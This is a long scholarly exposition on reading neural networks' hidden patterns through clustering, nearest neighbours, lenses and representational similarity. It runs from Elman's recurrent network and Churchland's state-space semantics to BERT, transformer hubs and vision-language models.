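The network could not have predicted every word exactly, because many words can follow "woman eat". So Elman compared its outputs with the actual frequencies of the words that followed each sentence beginning. He measured their similarity with the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. The mean cosine was 0.916, so the network had learned roughly which words were likely to come next.

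Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through once more and clustered the average hidden pattern for each of the 29 words. The tree had one main branch for verbs and another for nouns. The verbs divided into those that need an object, those that never take one, and those that can do either. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into people and animals. There were also separate branches for large and small animals, and for edible and breakable things.

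Elman treats nearby patterns as a class and larger regions of activation space as broader categories, so a cluster could be what carries content. He also points out that the network has no information about what its categories are about. An interpreter who labels a branch "food" knows what cookies are, but the network has information only about the positions in which the word *cookie* occurs.

Elman also tested the network on 10,000 new sentences in which an invented word, *zog*, replaced *man*. The network had never received the input code for *zog* and did no further learning, yet the averaged pattern for *zog* had the same position relative to the other words as the pattern for *man* had. Elman takes this to show that a word's meaning depends on its context. It also shows that a word's place in the tree may depend very little on the word itself. The weights from *zog*'s input unit had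 presumably never been trained, because that unit had never been on. If so, *zog* could resemble *man* only because the words that came before it were similar to those that came before *man*.

Tony Plate had pointed out to Elman that averaging a word's hidden patterns across contexts can mislead, because it could produce categories even in a network that had learned nothing. Each hidden pattern combines the effect of the current word with the effect of the words before it. In an untrained network, the effects of any two words differ by about the same amount, because their input codes are unrelated. Averaging keeps the effect of the word itself but replaces the effects of the preceding words with their mean. *Cookie* and *bread* tend to follow the same words, so their means are more similar than those of *cookie* and *chase*, which follow different words.

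For example, suppose the words' own effects place every pair of words 1 unit apart, and words from different categories also differ by 0.5 in their average context, at right angles to the first difference. Two words from the same category are then 1 unit apart, and two from different categories are about 1.12 apart, which is enough for the tree to group words by category.

### What averaging removes

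Averaging can also hide differences between occurrences of the same word. If a word's token pattern is (0.1, 0.9) in half of its contexts and (0.9, 0.1) in the other half, its averaged pattern is (0.5, 0.5), which the word never produces. A tree built from averages will treat this word as identical to one that always produces (0.5, 0.5), even though every token pattern of the first word is 0.57 away from that of the second.

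To check for this, Elman clustered the patterns for all the occurrences, which meant comparing roughly 380 million pairs. The tree was too large to print, but he reports that it matched the tree of averages, except that each word at a tip branched into its individual occurrences. No occurrence of one word fell on another word's branch. In this network, the occurrences of each word formed their own group, so the averages were not artificial like (0.5, 0.5).

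Context partly determined the arrangement within each group, which the averages had hidden. Elman printed the branches for some occurrences of *boy* and *girl*. With some exceptions, *boy* at the start of a sentence was on a different branch from *boy* at the end, and the occurrences at the end grouped by the words before them. The branches for *girl* were arranged similarly.

Elman's check shows that the averages were fair summaries for his vocabulary, in which every word was either a noun or a verb. Averages are most misleading for words with several uses, and a network that processes real English has to handle words like *run* and *play*, which can be nouns or verbs. Elman's sentences could not show whether the occurrences of such a word would stay on one branch.

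The check does not fully address Plate's point either. He had recommended testing whether each occurrence of a word is closer to other occurrences of the same word than to those of different words, and Elman's network passes. But an untrained network could also pass if the current word affects the hidden pattern more than the preceding words do. In the numerical example above, different words are at least 1 unit apart, so the occurrences of one word will stay together without any learning if context moves them by no more than about 0.5.

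Elman does not report running the same cluster analysis on an untrained network, which would be the natural control. His prediction results are therefore better evidence than the cluster tree that the network learned about categories, since an untrained network would not produce the right frequencies for the next word.

Some properties of a word, such as its grammatical role, depend on the individual occurrence. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, calls the relationships in his earlier tree static, and contrasts "The rock broke the window" with "The window broke". *Window* is a noun in both sentences but the subject only in the second. Averaging the hidden patterns for *window* can show that the word is a noun, but it blends occurrences as a subject with occurrences as an object. Clustering individual occurrences avoids this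 blending, but Elman noted in 1990 that clustering treats hidden patterns separately and loses the order in which one leads to the next.

### Word trees without a network

Finch and Chater (1992), in *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, built a tree of nouns and verbs without a neural network, directly from 40 million words of internet newsgroup text. They wanted to know how a learner could find grammatical categories without knowing any grammar, and they started from the linguist's replacement test, in which two words belong to the same category if one can take the other's place.

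For each of the 1,000 most common words in the text, Finch and Chater counted how often each of the 150 most common words appeared immediately before it, two places before it, immediately after it and two places after it. This gave 600 counts per word. They compared the words' counts using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on the order of the counts rather than their exact sizes, and used the results to build a tree.

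The main branches of the cluster tree closely matched standard categories such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions. Finch and Chater set aside a small number of items with no clear category, such as single letters. Of the rest, fewer than 5% were on a branch with the wrong label. That figure slightly understates the error, because they labelled each branch after seeing which category was most common on it. Some of the smaller branches grouped words by meaning, putting *finally* with *eventually* and several countries together.

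Each word's counts combine all its occurrences, so this method also has an averaging problem. One branch contained words that appear about equally often as nouns and as verbs. When Finch and Chater clustered short sequences of words instead, these ambiguous words behaved like nouns after a determiner such as *the*, and like verbs before an object pronoun such as *them*. The "noun or verb" branch came from pooling the two uses, much like the point (0.5, 0.5).

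Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, argues that these results undermine the standard interpretation of hidden-layer clusters. Clustering had seemed to connect weights and activations with more familiar concepts and rules. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that a fully interpreted cluster analysis was the closest thing connectionism had to a classical theory of competence, meaning an account of what a system knows. But if counting words produces the same categories, Thornton says, analyses like Elman's mainly describe the statistics of the training environment rather than the network. He acknowledges that the evidence concerns only one domain, language, and seems to bear directly on only one type of network.

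Thornton's conclusion does hold in the case Plate described. If averages from an untrained network would produce the same tree, the tree is evidence only about the order of words in the corpus. His argument also rules out treating a branch of nouns as a sign that the network knows more about grammar than word statistics can provide.

But this conclusion needs a closer comparison between the two kinds of tree. Finch and Chater used real text, while Elman used artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 29 words. Finch and Chater's counts also included the two words after each word, which Elman's network had not yet received when it formed its pattern, although training did push it to anticipate the next one. A stricter test would be to build one tree from word counts in Elman's sentences and another from his network's hidden patterns, and see where they differ.

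Huckle, in *Grouping Words Using Statistical Context*, built trees from much smaller collections of text, using only the words immediately next to each word. Days of the week grouped together, as did numbers, but groups this neat covered only a small proportion of the 1,000 words. In Anthony Trollope's novels, the group Huckle labelled as family members included *mind*, and the group for parts of the body included *chair* and *sister*. Huckle warns that such trees are hard to compare rigorously and that it is easy to focus on the attractive groups and overlook the others. Both warnings apply equally to trees made from hidden patterns.

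Clustering the hidden patterns could still be informative about the network even if it produced the same tree as clustering word counts. The hidden patterns can show what a trained network did pick up from a text, provided that an untrained network gives a different result, whereas word counts show only what a learner could pick up. Thornton nearly grants this when he says that Finch and Chater have effectively shown that Elman's network samples a particular statistic, which amounts to a theory of what the network computes. Such a theory is information about the network, although it does not explain how the network carries out the computation.

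Any body of text also has many statistics. Thornton mentions counts over longer sequences, over sequences with gaps, and over sequences in which category labels replace the words. With so many, one would probably match almost any tree. Which one matches a particular network's tree then depends on the network as well as the data. For example, NETtalk's training words contained information about both letters and sounds, but its vowels grouped mainly by letter and its consonants more by sound. Churchland and Sejnowski add that the arrangement of the consonants varied between networks trained on the same sample of words.

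*Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) makes a similar point about a network of Elman's type trained on strings from a finite-state grammar, which generates each string by moving through a fixed set of states. Cluster analysis showed that the hidden patterns encoded information about the whole path through the grammar, to the extent that it was relevant to prediction. Counts like Finch and Chater's, which extend only two places in each direction, could miss this information, though longer counts might capture it.

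### Clusters in a transformer

Transformers allow a more direct test of Thornton's objection, because all the layers of one model have learned from the same text. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered hidden patterns from BERT, a 12-layer language model that Google introduced in 2018, to find groupings that researchers had not thought to look for.

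Dalvi and colleagues took 250,000 sentences of news text and recorded BERT's hidden patterns for about 210,000 word occurrences. If BERT had split a word into pieces, they averaged the patterns of the pieces. They then clustered the patterns with Ward's method and cut the tree for each layer into 1,000 clusters. Their trees kept every occurrence separate, unlike the main trees for NETtalk and Elman's network. This many patterns form about 22 billion pairs to compare, and Dalvi and colleagues estimated that 200,000 patterns need about 400 gigabytes of memory.

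The clusters changed considerably from layer to layer. In BERT's embedding layer, which comes before the 12 main layers, many clusters consisted of words that shared a sequence of letters. Such clusters became steadily less common in later layers. Clusters that matched parts of speech were found mainly in the middle and higher layers. Clusters of words that began a sentence appeared mostly in the last layers, even though BERT receives each word's position as part of its input.

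This is hard to reconcile with the idea that clustering describes only the training data. The training text and the test sentences were the same for every layer, so the differences must come from what BERT does between layers. Even if each layer reflects a different statistic of the text, as a defender of Thornton could say, the clusters would still show which statistic each layer reflects, and that is a fact about BERT.

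Three annotators examined a random sample of 279 of the 1,000 final-layer clusters and judged 243 of them (87%) to be meaningful. Their agreement was reasonable, with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the standard was fairly low, since any recognisable linguistic relation counted, including a shared spelling pattern. The 87% would be more informative if annotators had also judged clusters built from word counts or from an untrained BERT.

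Only some of the clusters matched standard grammatical categories. Dalvi and colleagues counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's occurrences had the same tag. By this measure, 30% of the final layer's clusters matched a part of speech, and 50% did when the tags were merged into nine broad classes. Other clusters were finer than parts of speech. For example, a part-of-speech tagger would have given the same tag to decimal numbers used as percentages and those used for sums of money, but the two uses formed separate, neighbouring clusters on the tree.

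One cluster combined words for female relatives, such as *Moms* and *Granny*, with *Maid*, *Nanny* and *housekeeper*. Dalvi and colleagues report that the sentences containing these words did not make the person's gender explicit, and they attribute the grouping to BERT's training data. The cluster describes the data, as Thornton would expect, but it also shows that the trained model retains the association. The distances alone cannot show whether BERT uses that association when making a prediction.

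The choice of words limits what the study can show about context. To keep the analysis manageable, Dalvi and colleagues removed words that occurred only once or more than ten times, as well as grammatical words such as *the*. This excluded many common words with several meanings, for which the difference between token patterns and averaged patterns should matter most.

Averages also worked poorly at a later stage, when Dalvi and colleagues wanted to assign new word occurrences to the clusters they had already labelled. They first matched each one to the cluster with the nearest mean. This was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes, which made the mean a poor guide to membership. A logistic classifier, which learns boundaries between the clusters, worked better. Its precision was 75% on occurrences it had not trained on.

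## Labelling a hidden pattern by its nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour labelling compares a new pattern with individual patterns whose labels the analyst already knows, and copies the label of the closest one. It does not use cluster means, which worked poorly for Dalvi and colleagues.

### From distances to a label

The analyst first stores a reference set, which is a list of patterns r₁, r₂, ..., rₙ with labels y₁, y₂, ..., yₙ. For a new hidden pattern h, the rule is

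label(h) = yⱼ, where j is the number that makes d(h, rⱼ) smallest.

Here d is the chosen distance measure. A common variant takes the k closest reference patterns and assigns whichever label most of them have.

Suppose that, of the five patterns in the clustering example, A and B are known vowels, C and D are known consonants, and E is new. E is 0.424 from B, 0.447 from D, and exactly 0.5 from both A and C. With k = 1, E is labelled a vowel. With k = 3, its label depends on whether the program lists A or C third. The list of distances, unlike the cluster tree, shows how close this decision was.

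Nearest-neighbour labelling doesn't require the analyst to decide where to cut a tree. Unlike clustering, however, it needs labels from the start, and it can only assign labels that are in the reference set. If E came from a comma, the rule would still label it a vowel or a consonant. The analyst can reject matches beyond a maximum distance, but then has to choose that distance.

The labels can also be words or whole sentences instead of categories, in which case researchers usually skip the vote and list the k closest. The rule also works on a network's outputs. Niklasson and Boden scored their network's outputs by the closest pattern.

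### The choice of distance

Two reasonable measures can pick different neighbours. Let h = (1, 1), a = (3, 3) and b = (1, 0.5).

| Measure | h and a | h and b | Nearest to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (smaller is closer) | 2.83 | 0.50 | b |
| Cosine (larger is closer) | 1.00 | 0.95 | a |

The cosine is the inner product of two patterns divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. Pattern a is h multiplied by three, so a and h point in the same direction.

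The geometry doesn't show which measure is right. Suppose a later logistic unit has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −4. Its activity is 0.12 for h, 0.08 for b and 0.88 for a, so for this unit h is like b. A unit with weights of 10 and −10 and no bias has an activity of 0.50 for both h and a, but 0.99 for b, so for that unit h is like a.

In large networks, a few units can determine the result. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into one contribution per hidden unit and averaged these over random pairs of words from Wikipedia, using four transformers with 768 units in each layer. In two of the later layers of one transformer, XLNet, a single unit supplied about 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the most influential unit had a mean activity of 180, while the other units averaged about −0.08. A value that large dominates the cosine.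 For example, the patterns (1, 0, 180) and (0, 1, 180) have a cosine of 0.99997, but without the third unit their cosine is 0.

A unit that was always near 180 would raise every cosine but might not change the ranking of neighbours. So Timkey and van Schijndel also checked whether the same pairs remained similar after removing the most influential unit. The new cosines accounted for only 3% of the variation in the old ones in XLNet's final layer, and 5% in BERT's eleventh. Removing the unit had much less effect in early layers. They reached similar conclusions using Euclidean distance.

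Timkey and van Schijndel then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The units that dominated the cosine did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. A few units can therefore largely determine a list of neighbours without being comparably important to the model's predictions. They recommend standardising, which means subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. But it also assumes that all units should count equally, and the network may not treat them that way.

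### Hubs

Another problem is that, in a high-dimensional space, a point can be the nearest neighbour of many others just because it is at the centre. If every coordinate of a point comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, two random points in n dimensions are typically about √(2n) apart. With 300 dimensions that is 24.5, and nearly all pairs are close to this distance. But a point at the exact centre is only about √n, or 17.3, from a typical point, so it would be the nearest neighbour of almost every other point without resembling any of them in particular.

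A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, identify hubs using a standard measure called k-occurrence. A point's k-occurrence is the number of other points that have it among their k nearest neighbours, and within a single set of points it averages k. They set k to 10 and counted a point as a hub if its k-occurrence was at least 100.

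They ran 50,000 short fragments of text from each of three collections through five language models, and compared the final-layer patterns at the end of each fragment. For one of the collections, Euclidean distance produced 404 hubs in Pythia and 41 in OLMo. In Pythia, one fragment was among the ten nearest neighbours of 887 others. The hubs mostly appeared next to fragments with unrelated meanings. Switching to the cosine reduced Pythia's count to 156 but left OLMo's at 41. The distances were less tightly bunched than in the normal-distribution example, so that example is more useful for explaining the tendency than for predicting the numbers.

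Nielsen and colleagues advise correcting for hubs, the patterns that are close to everything, before comparing patterns in this way. One correction doubles the cosine of two patterns, then subtracts each pattern's average cosine with its own nearest neighbours, which lowers the scores of hubs relative to other patterns.

### Neighbours in translation networks

Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, used neighbours to compare a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions with a six-layer transformer, two designs then competing in machine translation. They trained both to translate from English to German and from German to English, then ran 100,000 new sentences through them.

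They kept each word's hidden pattern from the top layer of the encoder, the part of the network that processes the source sentence. They then listed the ten nearest neighbours of each occurrence of a word by cosine similarity. Two occurrences of the same word can have different lists, so neighbours can help to separate word senses.

Ghader and Monz compared each list with two others. The first contained the ten nearest neighbours of the word's embedding, the fixed pattern with which the word enters the network. The second contained the word's synonyms, antonyms, and more general and more specific terms from WordNet, a lexical database, or its German counterpart.

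| Average share of the ten neighbours | Recurrent, English–German | Recurrent, German–English | Transformer, English–German | Transformer, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also neighbours of the word's embedding | 18% | 24% | 37% | 33% |
| Related to the word in WordNet or its counterpart | 24% | 51% | 67% | 74% |

The transformer's neighbours were more often related in meaning than the recurrent network's, especially for nouns. The recurrent network's neighbours were more similar in grammatical structure. Ghader and Monz compared the phrase around each word with the phrases around its neighbours. From English to German, the structural similarity was 0.38 for the recurrent network and 0.31 for the transformer. From German to English, the scores were only 0.12 and 0.11.

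In the part of the recurrent network that reads left to right, 12% of the neighbours matched those of the embedding, compared with 24% in the part that reads right to left. The left-to-right figure fell as the sentence went on. Ghader and Monz conclude that the left-to-right part retains more of the context and less of the word.

They describe the 18% and 24% in the table's first row as shares of the information in the hidden patterns. This goes too far, because a slight move in a crowded region can change all ten of a pattern's neighbours, while a long move in an empty region may change none. The table's two rows are also hard to compare, because the embedding list always has ten words and the WordNet list can have more or fewer. The contrast between the architectures is more reliable, since both were tested against the same lists of related words, but the networks differed in depth and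 width as well as in whether they were recurrent.

*From Associations to Activations* (2026) measures the same sort of overlap, comparing words' neighbours in the hidden layers of large language models with their neighbours in several other spaces, including one built from the models' behaviour. It uses six neighbour-list lengths (k), from 5 to 200, so that the result need not depend on any one length.

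### Describing image patches with sentences

Researchers now also use nearest neighbours to interpret patterns that did not come from words. Many systems that answer questions about images combine a vision network with a language model. The vision network produces a pattern for each small patch of the image, and a connecting network converts it to the width that the language model accepts. The language model then processes the converted pattern as if it were a word, although it may not correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

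Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, built their reference set from nearly three million image captions. They ran the captions through the language model and stored hidden patterns for words at eight layers, with at most 20 per vocabulary item. For each image patch, they looked up the five stored patterns with the highest cosine similarity. A patch showing a clock tower, for example, might match the pattern for *clocks* in a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks.

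GPT-5 judged whether the words fitted the patch, and it agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.68). Averaged over 15 systems and all the layers studied, 68% of patches passed when the reference set was token patterns, but only 32% did when it was the model's table of word embeddings. This is a strong argument for using token patterns as references, since embeddings contain no information about the surrounding input.

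However, the standard was generous. A patch passed if any of its five words fitted, and a word could fit by naming something elsewhere in the image or a related idea. Captions also had an advantage because they mostly describe visible things, while a model's vocabulary is full of punctuation and word fragments. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of captions may have influenced the judgements.

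Much smaller reference sets still made most patches interpretable. In a test on three of the systems, the full set made 72% of patches interpretable, a random 1% of it made 67% interpretable, and a random 0.1% made 58% interpretable. A smaller set mainly makes the descriptions less precise. The test does not show what would happen with a different kind of text, such as legal documents.

The layer the references come from also matters. Patches entering the language model were often closest to word patterns from its middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, rather than its first. A researcher who compared patterns only within the same layer would have missed these matches.

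### The inputs that activate a unit most

Researchers can label a single unit or a sparse autoencoder's direction by finding what the inputs that activate it most have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a unit's label can depend heavily on which inputs are available, although this method looks more direct than measuring distances.

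"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" uses about 625,000 sentences from four collections and records BERT's final-layer pattern for a special marker at the start of each sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 was most active for those about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, it was most active for sentences that began with a date and reported an event. Among sentences from novels, it was most active for those describing people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each collection suggested a clear but different label for the unit.

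Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a unit, but in only 14% of the random sets. Units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. However, when Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences along random directions in activation space, annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets. So finding a pattern in a unit's top examples is no evidence that the network uses that unit, or any other particular direction, to represent something.

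Their main explanation involves nearest neighbours. Suppose the Quora sentences that most activate the first unit have patterns near (0.9, 0.1), and the Wikipedia sentences that most activate it have patterns near (0.9, 0.8). Its activity is 0.9 for both groups, but the groups are far apart. The sentences within each group are close together, and nearby sentences in BERT tend to have similar topics, so the annotator sees a shared topic and credits it to the unit. A simple classifier could tell the four collections apart from their hidden-layer patterns, which supports this explanation. However, some annotators were also much quicker than others to see patterns in the sentences.

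Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues paired units with common words and tested whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the unit's activity increased. In any one collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four collections for about 2% of pairs, which is far above chance for four collections at once but a small fraction of the rate in any single collection.

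Later work, such as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), attributes the conflicting labels to units that respond to several unrelated things. The obvious precaution is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes its examples from at least two parts of a large mixed collection, and studies units that promote one particular next word, which should behave more consistently. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit was most active only in one kind of text.

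### Reading a pattern as words

The logit lens labels a hidden pattern with words from a language model's own vocabulary. The model has a list of output weights uⱼ for each vocabulary item, and it normally applies them to the final hidden pattern to predict the next item. The logit lens applies them to a pattern from an earlier layer:

scoreⱼ = uⱼ · h

It then lists the items with the highest scores. Models usually rescale h before this step, but the principle is the same.

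Krojer and colleagues treat this as nearest-neighbour labelling with output weights as the reference patterns. This describes the procedure correctly, but the scores are inner products, not distances. With h = (1, 1), a word with weights (3, 0) scores 3 and a word with weights (1, 0.5) scores 1.5. The first word becomes the label, even though the second is closer by both Euclidean distance and cosine. The model also uses these weights to compute its output, so at the final layer the scores give the pattern's actual effect on the prediction.

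Nielsen and colleagues found hubs in this comparison too, but they were mostly common items such as commas and *the*, which are likely to come next. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was right 39% of the time on one collection, compared with 28% for other predictions. Correcting for these hubs would remove something the model had learned.

The logit lens uses weights meant for prediction, so it tends to show what comes next rather than what is there. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, which has words printed inside an image, the logit lens returned *potato* at the patch where their own method returned *couch*.

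Using the logit lens before the final layer assumes that later layers leave the meaning of each direction unchanged. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method is unreliable and fails to give plausible predictions for some models. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final output.

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how a small change to a pattern would alter the final layer. For layer ℓ, it averages these effects over 1,000 prompts, and over the current and all later positions in each, to produce a table Jℓ. The scores are uⱼ · (Jℓ h), again with some rescaling. If Jℓ left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely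 in the last several layers and diverge earlier, where the logit lens is less reliable. In roughly the first third of the model, even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. In its basic form, it can also name only concepts that are single vocabulary items.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At one point in the sentence, the lens gave *nine* in the middle layers, then *seven*, and finally the next piece of the word being copied. None of the arithmetic appeared in the output.

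Another of their experiments is relevant to every reading based on distance. They took the model's pattern for a concept, subtracted the average pattern for 100 other concepts, and split the result into two parts. One was a sum of up to 16 of the directions that the Jacobian lens reads, and the other was the remainder. The readable part made up only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport. Swapping the readable part of its choice for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

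Euclidean distance between such patterns would depend mostly on the leftover part, which had little effect on what the model reported, so two patterns could be close neighbours and still lead to different answers. The leftover part still has a function, because the model could write fluently when the researchers suppressed the part that the lens reads.

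## Position in activation space as a theory of content

Researchers who use cluster trees and lists of neighbours take distance as evidence of what a hidden pattern represents. The philosopher Paul Churchland went further in his state-space semantics ("state space" is another term for activation space), holding that a pattern has its content partly because of where it lies relative to other patterns. If so, measuring the distances between a network's hidden patterns means measuring part of their meaning.

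If distances between patterns help to constitute their content, the theory needs a reason to prefer one measure of distance over another. Euclidean distance and the cosine can give the same pattern different nearest neighbours, and so imply different contents for it. An analyst who uses distances only as evidence can try both measures.

### From axes to relative positions

Churchland began with a simpler idea, that the axes of the space give patterns their meaning. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, gives the example of a colour space in which each axis stands for a range of wavelengths. A colour's position along the axes is its content, so two patterns have the same content only if they match on every axis.

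Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked this idea in a long exchange with Churchland during the 1990s. They argued that two people can share a thought even though their brains have different connections and respond with different activity, so a theory of content has to explain how different networks could represent the same thing. If content depends on the axes, the theorist must first find out what each axis stands for, which is the sort of thing the theory was supposed to explain. And if one network has ten hidden units and another has fifty, there is no way to pair up all the axes.

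In 1998 Churchland stopped defining a point's content by its position along the axes of activation space. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, quotes his new formulation, in which a point's content is determined by its position relative to all the other points that have content and by its causal relations to stable features of the environment. Churchland imagined two networks that sort faces into four families. The averaged pattern for each family is its prototype, and lines between the four prototypes form a solid shape. On this view, the networks represent the families in the same way if the shape is the same in both, even if its place and angle differ.

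Churchland's main real example was Garrison Cottrell's face-recognition network, which had 80 hidden units. It identified 98% of new photographs of the people it had learned and correctly classified the gender of strangers about 80% of the time. Faces occupied one part of its activation space and other scenes another, and the part for faces divided into male and female. Churchland took a point halfway between the male and female prototypes to represent a face of ambiguous gender. As with linear probes, a clean division of only 77 training pictures proves little in a space with 80 axes. The network's accuracy on strangers is better evidence that the division was meaningful.

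Churchland thought there would generally be only one way to match two such shapes, but regular shapes are an exception. If five hues are equally spaced around a circle, ten ways of labelling the points give exactly the same distances, and eight of them put red at a different point. The distances alone therefore can't determine which point represents red, so the causal relations must do so.

Less regular shapes make it easier to identify categories from their similarities. Townsend describes a 2012 study by Raizada and Connolly, who had brain scans from six people for eight categories of stimulus. They treated one person's categories at a time as unknown, tried every possible labelling, and kept the one whose similarities between categories best fitted those of the other people. This gave the right label in 44 of 48 cases, while random labelling would average six.

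### Laakso and Cottrell's experiment

Churchland proposed a formula for comparing two shapes. For each line AB in one network and the matching line A′B′ in the other, it takes the difference in length as a share of the total length, and then averages:

similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

The formula penalises differences in size. If three prototypes are 3, 4 and 5 apart in one network and 6, 8 and 10 apart in another, the triangles have the same shape but the formula gives 0.67. Churchland then presented a different method by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, which gives 1 in this case.

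Their method runs the same inputs through networks A and B, and calculates the distance between every pair of hidden patterns within each network:

d_A(i, j) = ‖h_A(i) − h_A(j)‖

d_B(i, j) = ‖h_B(i) − h_B(j)‖

Here h_A(i) is network A's hidden pattern for input i. The similarity of the two networks is the correlation between their lists of distances. Each distance is between two patterns in the same network, so the networks can have different numbers of units, and we don't need to know what any unit stands for. *How Can I Know What You Think?* presents the same technique and suggests that people can compare neural representations in this way even if they can't compare their experiences.

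Laakso and Cottrell's networks had to classify 627 colour chips from the Munsell Book of Color, a standard collection of colour samples, as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The input was each chip's reflectance spectrum, which records how much light the chip reflects at each wavelength. The spectrum was encoded in four ways, but accounts of the number of input units differ. Townsend gives a range of 3 to 96, while Shea lists 96, 12, 5 and 1. With 627 chips, there are 196,251 pairwise distances to compare for each network.

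| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Networks with three hidden units and the same input encoding | above 0.9 |
| Input layer with hidden layer, in networks with three hidden units | about 0.2 |
| Networks with different numbers of hidden units, from three to ten | about 0.9 |
| Input layer with hidden layer, in those networks | about 0.3 |
| Ten networks with five hidden units, the same encoding and different starting weights | 0.93 |

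Distances were also clearly correlated between networks with different encodings, except when one network used the "sequential" encoding, which assigned codes to the chips instead of deriving them directly from the spectra. Networks with one or two hidden units did not learn the task well enough. Townsend reports these figures and got similar ones when he repeated the experiments. He describes the statistic as Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation coefficient, whereas Shea describes a comparison of rank orders, which would not reflect how much longer one distance is than another. The descriptions may differ because there are two papers on the method.

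The low correlations with the input layer show that the networks had not simply copied the arrangement of their inputs. The high correlations between hidden layers answer the objection about numbers of units, at least as a matter of measurement. Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that an extra unit must add a dimension of meaning, and that "wet and potable" does not mean the same as "wet and potable and H2O". Shea points out that this reply still assumes that each unit is a dimension of meaning. The experiment counts against that assumption, because going from three hidden units to ten made little difference to the relative distances.

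They also argued that calling two contents similar makes no sense unless the theory defines what would make them identical. Shea accepts the principle but thinks that Laakso and Cottrell can satisfy it, since identity is the limiting case of similarity, a correlation of 1. Identity may be rare in practice, but two networks with the same design and starting weights would reach it if they received the same training in the same order.

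Even a perfect correlation would show only that two arrangements match, and a network for colours could in principle have the same arrangement as a network for musical notes. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by presenting both networks with the same colour chips, which supplies the causal relations in Churchland's formulation. Calvo Garzón objected to this restriction in 2003 because people who share a concept have rarely learned it from the same examples. Townsend answers that researchers can compare prototypes instead, which requires only that the networks share categories. He compared networks that had learned five hues with networks that had learned ten from a larger set of chips, and the distances between the five shared prototypes correlated at 0.90.

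### What a high correlation can hide

Townsend also tested the method on networks that identified people from photographs, using two collections of faces, CAFE and Yale. He correlated the distances between all patterns, and did the same separately for the distances between prototypes (one for each person) and the distances between different photographs of the same person.

| Distances compared | 80 hidden units, CAFE | 80 hidden units, Yale | 5 to 25 hidden units, CAFE | 5 to 25 hidden units, Yale |
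|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patterns | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Prototypes | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Photographs of one person | 0.66 | 0.87 | below 0.1 | 0.23 |

In every network, photographs of the same person were closer together than photographs of different people. This was enough to produce a high overall correlation, even though the smaller networks' representations had almost nothing else in common. The same effect could partly explain Laakso and Cottrell's correlations of 0.9, although the prototypes did match across Townsend's own colour networks.

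This is awkward for Churchland. The face networks identified at least 91% of the photographs that Townsend had withheld from training, so it is natural to say that two of the small networks represent the same person. But on Churchland's theory, their representations of that person would have quite different contents, because the prototypes are arranged in unrelated ways.

Neuroscientists use a closely related method, representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, introduced it to compare models with brain recordings, where it is hard to match units to recorded cells or parts of a scan. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure in machine learning, subtracts the mean pattern and then compares inner products between patterns instead of distances. Neither method shows how a system produces its patterns. Dujmović,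 Bowers and colleagues, in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, argue that wrong inferences about mechanism could explain why RSA studies contradict one another. For example, if every animal in a set of pictures is standing on grass, a system that detects animals and one that detects grass can produce the same distances.

### Clusters as the bearers of content

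Shea gives distances a smaller role. They determine which patterns belong to a group, and the group carries the content. To find these groups, he runs the training inputs through a trained network, discards the few it gets wrong, and clusters the hidden patterns produced by the rest.

He then assigns each cluster a property that its inputs share, that distinguishes them from the inputs in other clusters, and that is causally or constitutively relevant to whatever the output units represent. In NETtalk, for example, whether a letter is a vowel is relevant to how it sounds, so the cluster of vowel patterns represents that the current letter is a vowel. If the *y* in *yes* produced a pattern in that cluster, the network would be misrepresenting it as a vowel.

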